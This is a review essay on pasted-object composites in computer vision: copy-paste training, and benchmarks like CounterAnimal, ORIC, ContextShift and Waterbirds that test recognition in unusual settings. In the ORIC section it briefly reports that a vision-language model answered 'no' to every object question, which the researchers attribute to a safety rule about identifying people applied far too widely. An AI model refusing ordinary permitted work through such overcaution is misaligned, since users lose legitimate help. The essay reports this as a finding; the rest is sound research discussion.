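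In *Synthetic Object Compositions for Scalable and Accurate Learning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated 20 million objects on white backgrounds, cut them out and combined 5 to 20 of them in each picture. A diffusion model then generated a matching background and relit the whole scene. Relighting sometimes distorted small objects or turned a blue object red, so the program mixed some of each object's original appearance back in. It also softened the masks.

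The researchers trained a network on 10,000 of these composites, without any photographs, and tested it on COCO. Its mask score was 6.3 with plain pasting, 10.6 with the generated background and new light, and 12.8 after the program partly restored the original appearance. The program's processing of the composites therefore makes a large difference when every training object is pasted, as in the kitchen. But it changes the background, light and edges together, so we can't tell from the scores how much each contributes.

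Huang and colleagues also question the value of realistic placement. Without the final improvements, a detector trained on layouts that ignored the objects' categories scored 10.0, while one trained on layouts copied from COCO scored 8.6. They argue that realistic layouts bring back shortcuts, such as cars tending to appear large and near the bottom of a photograph. But detectors trained on COCO photographs score above 40 on the same measure, so the ranking may not hold for networks that also train on photographs.

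Adding new objects improved a detector more than rearranging the same ones. With 50,000 composites, using a million different objects instead of 100,000 raised its score from 38.4 to 40.1. Making 400,000 composites instead of 50,000 from the same 100,000 objects raised it only from 38.8 to 39.5. Composites also helped when photographs were scarce. When only 1% of COCO's training photographs were used, adding composites raised the mask score by 6.6 points.

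### Does more realism help?

Agarwal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Object-Centric Data Synthesis for Category-level Object Detection*, compared four ways of making composites. They trained a detector to find toy cars, cans, snack boxes and ramen boxes, and tested it on real videos of objects it hadn't seen before:

- **Cut-Paste** pastes objects at random onto real backgrounds, with varied blending.
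- **Diffusion Copy-Paste** generates a background around the objects, pastes the original objects back in and roughly matches their colours.
- **3D Random Placement** renders 3D models under the light of a real scene, but leaves them floating in the air.
- **3D Copy-Paste** estimates the light and puts the models on real surfaces.

The table gives mAP at an overlap threshold of 0.5 for detectors trained on composites and 2.5% of the available real frames (about 290). The first column of scores is for detectors trained on the composites first and then the real frames, and the second is for detectors trained on both together.

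| Method | Real frames last | Mixed together |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-Paste | 55.6 | 34.8 |
| Diffusion Copy-Paste | 60.5 | 52.1 |
| 3D Random Placement | 62.8 | 51.7 |
| 3D Copy-Paste | 58.2 | 59.8 |

All four methods helped a lot, since the same detector scored only 15 when it trained on 500 real frames alone. The order of training mattered most for Cut-Paste, which lost 21 points when the researchers mixed real frames with composites instead of training on the real frames last. Finishing on real frames may reduce a detector's reliance on cut edges. It may also give the real frames more weight, because 290 frames are a small share of a mix that includes thousands of composites. When the researchers used 10% of the real frames, the gap for Cut-Paste fell to 5 points.

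The floating objects did best in the first column, which suggests that correct lighting can matter more than a sensible position. But the comparison doesn't isolate lighting, because the 3D models also appear from many more angles and against different backgrounds. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that 3D Copy-Paste gained less than expected because keeping objects on surfaces reduces the variety of viewpoints. Small differences between the methods are also unreliable, since a detector trained only on 3D Copy-Paste images scored 40 with 1,000 images and 27 with 2,000.

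In a factory study from September 2026, Araya-Martinez and colleagues limited themselves to 200 training images of car parts, all synthetic. In their best version, half the images were plain renders. For the other half, a vision-language model described real pictures of the factory, a diffusion model redrew a render to fit the description, and a program pasted the original rendered parts back on top.

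| 200 training images | mAP |
|---|---|
| Renders chosen at random | 0.697 |
| Renders chosen for similar brightness to the factory pictures | 0.720 |
| Renders chosen for similar overall appearance | 0.726 |
| Half with generated backgrounds, unrelated descriptions | 0.731 |
| Half with generated backgrounds, factory descriptions | 0.739 |

The total gain over random renders is 4.2 points on a 100-point scale, but choosing better renders provides 2.9 of those points without any pasting. Each score comes from a single training run, so the 0.8-point difference between the last two rows could be chance. The set-up would also suit the comparison of blending methods that Araya-Martinez and colleagues leave to future work, because half of the images contain parts that were not pasted in.

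Some systems draw new objects into a photograph instead of pasting them. *Controllable Multi-Object Insertion for Detection Data Augmentation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that plans a box for each new vehicle in a drone photograph, then has a generator draw the vehicle inside it. Adding these pictures to the training data raised a detector's average precision from 22.9 to 31.0 for buses and from 7.2 to 12.2 for trucks, two categories with few examples. Because the generator draws each vehicle to match the scene, the result supports adding rare objects to real scenes but is weak evidence about crude pastes.

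### Do paste-trained models do better on composites?

Training on composites helps classifiers recognise pasted objects, at least when the training and test composites come from the same process. In ImageNet-9, training on objects pasted onto backgrounds from random classes greatly raised accuracy on random backgrounds.

*ForAug* (2025) reports a similar effect for several designs, including ResNets and transformers. The method trains classifiers on recombined objects and backgrounds from ImageNet, then tests them on the same kind of composite. Classifiers trained on composites lost less accuracy when an object moved from a background typical of its class to an arbitrary one, mainly because their accuracy on arbitrary backgrounds rose. They also depended less on the object being in the centre of the picture.

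There seems to be no published test of whether copy-paste augmentation helps detectors on unharmonised composites like the elephant in the living room, but there are good reasons to expect it to. It shows the detector thousands of objects in unsuitable scenes, and training penalises the detector for each one it misses. The augmentation should also make the detector less likely to miss other objects near a pasted one. If an elephant is pasted beside a cup, the cup keeps its label, so training penalises the detector for missing the cup.

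A test would need two detectors that differ only in whether their training included copy-paste. The experimenter could test both detectors by sliding the same objects across the same rooms, and count misses, wrong labels and side effects separately. The test composites should use different masks and blending from the training composites, to check that any benefit isn't limited to one style of pasting.

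Even if training on pasted objects clearly improves a detector, the detector might be finding the elephant by its cut edge. To check, the experimenter could cut an elephant-shaped piece of carpet out of another photograph and paste that into the room instead. A detector that has learned to treat cut edges as a sign of an object would tend to draw a box around the carpet.

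## What a failure on a composite shows about a model

The elephant in the living room seems to support a simple argument about image recognition:

1. People can recognise the object in the composite.
2. Pasting the object changes nothing that matters to what it is.
3. The model fails to recognise it.
4. Therefore the model doesn't recognise objects as people do.
5. Therefore the model will fail in use.

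A well-controlled failure on a composite shows that something other than the object affects the model's answer. But one picture can't show how the model's method differs from a person's, or how often the model will fail in practice.

### Can people recognise the object?

Anyone who looks at the elephant picture for a few seconds can name the animal. Rosenfeld and colleagues write that people can recognise objects out of context, though more slowly, but they didn't test anyone on their composites.

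The claim is weaker for small objects and short viewing times. When people saw composites for a fifth of a second, moving a large object to an unsuitable photograph reduced their accuracy about as much as it reduced a network's, and they could name few of the smallest objects.

However, someone who checks photographs for a living can look for as long as they like. To judge whether a model could do that job, it is fairer to compare it with people who have unlimited time, and the claim then probably holds for large objects. To check, a tester could ask people to name every object in a test set, then drop the ones that most people get wrong.

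### Does the paste leave the object intact?

A cut-out can lose information even if its pixels stay the same. Rosenfeld and colleagues copied every pixel inside the mask unchanged, so the pasted elephant looks just as it did on the savanna. This is the best support for the claim that pasting changes nothing important, but it doesn't rule out such a loss.

Occlusion is one way this happens. If a tree hid one of the elephant's legs in the source photograph, the cut-out has three legs and a tree-shaped notch, and nothing in the living room explains the missing leg.

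Scale matters even more. When Zlotnikov and colleagues shrank objects in their original photographs, keeping the scene the same, detectors missed about twice as many of them on average. Enlarging the objects reduced misses by 9%. An editor who shrinks an elephant to fit under a ceiling therefore makes it harder to detect for reasons unrelated to the room. The new size can also change what the object is most likely to be. A knee-high elephant on a carpet is probably a toy, so "toy" would be an excusable answer, but "chair" would still be a mistake.

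Resizing also removes detail. Li scaled every object so that its longer side was 134 pixels. A horse 400 pixels long in its source photograph shrinks to a third of that length, so about nine pixels become one and the strands of its mane blur together. A bad mask does more obvious damage, such as cutting off an ear.

Pasting the same shrunken horse onto a plain grey background is a useful control, because the horse has lost the same detail. If a classifier recognises it on grey but not on the sea, lost detail alone can't explain the failure.

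### Did the model really fail?

A detector's result depends partly on which labels the tester accepts and how confident the model has to be. This is true even of apparently clear failures, such as drawing no box around an elephant or labelling it "chair".

ImageNet has no general label for elephants, only "African elephant", "Indian elephant" and "tusker". Suppose a classifier gives these labels probabilities of 0.25, 0.2 and 0.15, and gives "sofa" 0.3. Its top answer is "sofa", although it gave elephants a total of 0.6. Li avoids this problem by using such totals to calculate scores, and leaves out any label that fits two kinds of object.

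The wording of a label matters for CLIP, which compares a picture with short texts and picks the closest match. *From What to How* (2025) describes more than 220 cases in which CLIP models make errors involving ambiguous words, compound names such as "Egyptian cat", writing inside the picture, or misleading correlations. "Crane", for example, can mean a bird or a machine, so if a CLIP model fails to match a pasted bird with that label, the cause may be the ambiguous word rather than a failure to recognise the bird.

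A vision-language model can also fail because of how it answers questions. Li, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *ORIC*, asked models whether particular objects were in a photograph. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision answered "no" every time, so its answers show almost nothing about what it can recognise. The researchers attribute the constant "no" to a safety rule about identifying people, which the model applied far too widely.

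Detectors report only boxes above a confidence cut-off, so an object detected with a confidence of 0.4 counts as missed at a cut-off of 0.5 but not at 0.25. Rosenfeld and colleagues show only boxes above 0.5 for their strongest detector, so some of its apparent misses may have been low-confidence detections. But many misses remained when Zlotnikov and colleagues lowered their cut-off from 0.25 almost to zero, so the cut-off doesn't explain every miss.

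Lowering the cut-off also produces more false boxes, so misses alone can be misleading. In the ORIC test, two detectors used the same cut-off of 0.25:

| Detector | Present objects missed | Absent objects reported | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro | 8.3% | 44.9% | 73.4% |
| OWLv2 | 36.9% | 18.6% | 72.3% |

Grounding DINO does far better than OWLv2 when judged by misses, but only about as well when judged by all its answers. A tester who reports both kinds of error at several cut-offs can show that a failure doesn't depend on one arbitrary setting.

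### Does the model recognise objects differently from people?

Recognising objects "as people do" can mean giving the same answers or reaching them in the same way. If people and a model see the same picture under the same conditions, one clear failure by the model proves that their answers sometimes differ. But this is a weak conclusion, because two people's answers sometimes differ too.

Whether a model labels a picture correctly is poor evidence of how it chose the label. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) illustrates this with CLIP. Its method divides a picture into groups of similar patches, such as water, rock and feathers, then blocks the network's attention to one group at a time and measures how much worse the picture matches the label. In one photograph, CLIP correctly chose "water ouzel", a bird that lives by streams, mainly because of the water. In another,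 it relied on the animal but mistook a jaguar for a cheetah.

A difference in scores can also come from the test conditions. In the experiment with brief viewing, for example, the network had an enlarged crop and a fixed list of labels, and people had neither. Changing these conditions could change the gap in scores without changing how the network or people recognise objects.

A failure on a composite adds little support for the conclusion that models recognise objects differently from people. Unsuitable backgrounds mislead people too, so reliance on context alone doesn't distinguish models from people. Better evidence comes from changing one cue at a time and comparing the effects, or from checking whether people and models fail on the same pictures. The experiments with silhouettes and rotated objects did this and found differences, so the conclusion is probably true.

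### Will the model fail on unedited photographs?

Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that they produced errors just by sliding an object across a photograph, without optimising the pictures to fool the detectors. This suggests that the weakness is common, but real photographs don't contain cut edges or objects with lighting from another scene. To find out whether the failures carry over to real photographs, we need unedited pictures of objects in unusual settings.

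#### CounterAnimal

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, collected such photographs from iNaturalist, a website for sharing wildlife sightings. They removed unclear pictures and labelled the backgrounds by hand. For each kind of animal, they compared a CLIP model's accuracy on different backgrounds. They kept the animals for which accuracy varied by more than 5 percentage points, and put photographs with the best background in an "easy" group and those with the worst in a "hard" group. The test, CounterAnimal, has 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs of 45 kinds of animal. The CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but only 70.9% of those on grass.

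The table shows the accuracy of several models when they choose from all 1,000 ImageNet labels.

| Model | Easy | Hard | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, used to choose the groups | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, OpenAI's training data | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI's training data | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, carefully filtered data | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
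| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 |
| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |

Every model did worse on the hard group, including models that weren't used to select it. The drop was largest for the model used to select the group, as we would expect if some of the selected backgrounds were hard only for that model. It is also unfair to conclude that ImageNet models are generally more robust than CLIP, since the researchers searched only for CLIP's weaknesses.

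A bigger problem is that the two groups show different individual animals. The polar bears on grass might be farther away or in stranger poses than those on snow. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) tested this by cutting out each animal, enlarging it and replacing its surroundings with grey. If the background were the only cause of the gap between the groups, the gap should have vanished. For CLIP ViT-L/14 it shrank from 15.0 to 8.5 points, so more than half remained.

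This estimate could be wrong in either direction. Enlarging the animals may have removed differences in size as well as in background, which would exaggerate the background's share. But an animal that blends into its surroundings is harder to cut out cleanly, so bad masks could account for some of the remaining gap.

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi attribute even less of the gap to the background. The CLIP model they tested misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, a gap of 14.5 percentage points. By their method, the background caused only about 6% of the errors in the easy group and 7% in the hard group, or 2.0% of all the easy photographs and 3.4% of all the hard ones. It therefore accounts for about 1.4 points of the gap. In most of its errors, the model confused similar species.

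But their method probably misses some of the background's influence. It attributes an error to the background only if the wrong label depends mainly on background patches. If CLIP scores two species almost equally and a patch of grass puts the wrong one ahead, most of the evidence for the wrong label still comes from the animal, so the method doesn't count the error as a background error.

#### ORIC

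ORIC tests vision-language models on 1,000 COCO photographs with 2,000 yes-or-no questions. Half the questions are about objects that are present but unexpected. To find them, Li, Ling and colleagues gave GPT-5 the names of the larger objects in a photograph, without the picture, and asked whether a smaller object would be there too. They kept the objects for which it answered "no". The other half are about objects that are absent but would suit the scene. They found these by using CLIP to check which absent objects best matched a similar photograph.

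The table compares accuracy with that on POPE, an earlier set of questions about COCO photographs. Random guessing would give 50% on either test.

| Model | POPE | ORIC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.6% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 88.0% | 79.6% |
| InternVL3-9B | 88.7% | 77.0% |
| Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro | 85.1% | 73.4% |
| OWLv2 | 86.6% | 72.3% |

Small objects explain some of the gap, since they make up 45% of the present objects in ORIC but only 28% in POPE. They can't explain all of it, because GPT-5 did worse on ORIC at every object size. It found 94% of large objects in POPE and 84% in ORIC, and its results fell by 10 points for small objects and 17 points for medium ones.

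With randomly chosen objects in ORIC, GPT-5 missed 18% of those present and falsely reported 4% of those absent. Choosing unexpected objects raised its misses to 28%, and choosing plausible absent ones raised its false reports to 16%. Size may contribute to the rise in misses, because the unexpected objects all came from the smaller half of those in each photograph. GPT-5 may also be at a disadvantage, because the test uses objects whose presence GPT-5 itself had failed to guess from text.

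Labelling errors are not a major cause of the low scores. Li, Ling and colleagues checked 300 questions and found problems with six. When they had people answer 200 questions and used those answers as the key, Qwen3-VL still got only 79% right.

GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so these results don't describe the strongest models of late 2026. The closest newer figures come from *DO-Bench*, where models from early 2026 wrongly reported 7% to 13% of out-of-place objects in generated scenes as absent. Those scenes differ too much from ORIC's pictures for a comparison to show whether models have improved.

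#### ContextShift

ContextShift, the benchmark by Zlotnikov and colleagues, tests the same detectors on composites and on unedited photographs. It measures how well an object o suits a type of scene s with a score called normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI = log₂[P(o, s) / (P(o) × P(s))] / −log₂ P(o, s)

P(o) is the share of photographs that contain the object, P(s) is the share that show the scene, and P(o, s) is the share with both. Suppose elephants appear in 1% of photographs, savannas in 2%, and both together in 0.5%. They occur together 25 times as often as they would by chance, and the score is 4.64 / 7.64 = 0.61. A score of 0 means the object and scene are unrelated, and a negative score means they rarely occur together. Zlotnikov and colleagues calculated the scores by running a detector on about 1.8 million photographs of 365 types of scene. Pizza scored 0.87 with pizzerias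 and −0.18 with Zen gardens.

The rise of 90% to 227% in misses on composites with a single object is relative to the number of misses on the original photographs. A detector that missed 5 of 100 objects in the originals would miss about 16 in the composites if its misses rose by 227%. In a separate test on photographs that often contained several objects, misses rose by only 24% to 72%.

The researchers sorted 36,335 objects in unedited photographs into five equal groups by how well each object suited its scene. Detectors missed 29% to 66% more objects in the least suitable group than in the middle one. This suggests but doesn't prove that an unusual scene makes an object harder to detect even without cut edges or mismatched light. The groups contain different objects, and those in unusual scenes may also be smaller or partly hidden.

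Surprisingly, detectors also did worse when an object suited its scene very well. In composites, the share of objects with a well-fitting candidate box fell by 22.5% in the least suitable scenes, 3.6% in the middle group and 9.9% in the most suitable. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that a pasted object in a familiar scene may conflict with what the detector has learned about the object's usual light, size or position. That can't be the whole explanation, because misses were also 8% to 23% higher in the most suitable group of unedited photographs, where nothing had the wrong light. Familiar scenes such as kitchens may simply be more cluttered.

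#### From a test score to a failure rate

CounterAnimal, ORIC and ContextShift all suggest that models are less reliable when objects appear in unusual settings, even in unedited photographs. They don't show how often a model will fail in use, because that also depends on how common such settings are. Suppose a detector misses 10% of objects in ordinary settings and 20% in unusual ones. If 2% of objects are in unusual settings, it misses 10.2% overall. This small increase could still matter a great deal if the unusual cases include hazards such as a cow on a motorway.

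Fixing a model's failures on composites may not fix its failures on photographs. Zlotnikov and colleagues retrained one detector with about 11,000 extra images in which objects had new backgrounds, and it then missed 18% fewer objects in ordinary photographs. But adding images with random noise as the background reduced misses by 22%, and adding images with shrunken objects reduced them by 21%. The benefit therefore seems to come from more varied training rather than from learning to handle composites.

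### What composites offer that photographs don't

Composites can show the same object on many backgrounds. CounterAnimal has to compare polar bears on snow with other polar bears on grass, so it can't fully separate the effect of the background from differences between the bears. Li's test puts the same cut-outs on every kind of background, so one kind can't look worse than another just because its objects are harder to recognise.

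This control makes composites useful for comparing models. Li found 79 pairs of classifiers in which one was reliably better than the other across all the combinations of object and background, and none of these leads clearly reversed on the hardest combination. Composites can also reveal differences that do not appear in other tests. The five detectors in ContextShift all lost about half of their mAP on COCO-O, a collection that includes sketches, cartoons and paintings. But their misses on new backgrounds increased by 24% to 72%, depending on the detector.

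Waterbirds, which Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2019, shows both the strengths and the limits of composite benchmarks. As *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (2023) explains, the dataset's makers cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto scenes of land or water. A model must classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. The makers deliberately made the background a shortcut by placing most training waterbirds on water and most training landbirds on land. If 95 of every 100 training birds were on the matching background, a network that ignored the birds could classify 95% of the training images correctly.

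The test uses all four combinations of bird and background. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports these accuracies for a CLIP model that hadn't trained on Waterbirds:

| | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| Landbirds | 90.5% | 99.1% |

Accuracy averages 93.7% for the two matching combinations and 80.3% for the two mismatched ones, so a mismatch lowers it by 13.4 points. Every picture is a composite and each average covers both kinds of bird, so a general difficulty with pasted objects or with waterbirds can't explain the difference.

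Researchers usually report worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest of the four figures, here 70.1%. The average could be high despite this weakness if most test pictures had matching backgrounds. Rubinstein and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 83.6% for another version of CLIP, and raised it to 96.0% by cutting out the bird and replacing the background with grey. But their program chose which part of the picture to keep by using the correct answer, which would not be available in practice. When it chose without the answer, worst-group accuracy was only 86.8%.

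Waterbirds is therefore a good test of whether a model uses this particular shortcut, and whether a training method can prevent it. It can't measure several other things:

- **How much pasting itself lowers accuracy.** All four groups contain pasted birds, so there are no original photographs to compare them with.
- **Whether a model can find the bird.** The model only has to choose between two labels, and guessing would be right half the time.
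- **Whether a model recognises the species.** A model might recognise a bird but not know which of the two groups it belongs to.
- **How strongly ordinary training encourages reliance on backgrounds.** The makers decided how often birds and backgrounds match in the training set.
- **Whether a model uses other shortcuts.** *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* reports that a CLIP model's accuracy on baby pacifiers dropped by 69.1% when there was no baby in the picture.

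### When composites are the real input

Some systems have to process composites as part of their normal work. People share edited pictures online, sellers paste products onto attractive backgrounds, and advertisers put composites on posters and the sides of buses. A system that misses a pasted object in these settings, such as a handbag on a shopping site, has failed at its task, even though the picture is unnatural and a cut edge may have caused the error.

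The correct answer depends on the task. An image search for elephants should find one on a poster, but a driverless car shouldn't brake for an elephant printed on a van. The car has to recognise that the elephant is part of a flat surface, and its other sensors or the van's movement may help. A detector that labels the print as an elephant could cause the car more trouble than one that misses it.

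A poster or a printed vehicle also differs from the digital composites used in most experiments. The camera photographs the whole print, adding the same noise and blur to the pasted object and its background, and the light in the street falls on both. This may hide part of the mismatch, although the object's original shadows and highlights remain. Posters often contain writing as well, which can mislead CLIP models. A test for these systems should therefore use photographs of real prints.

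Someone who wants to get a banned item past an automatic filter can try many positions and backgrounds until the filter misses it. The average failure rate over random composites therefore understates the risk from deliberate misuse. Searches for worst cases, such as the search for misleading backgrounds in ImageNet-9, come closer to what a determined person could achieve.
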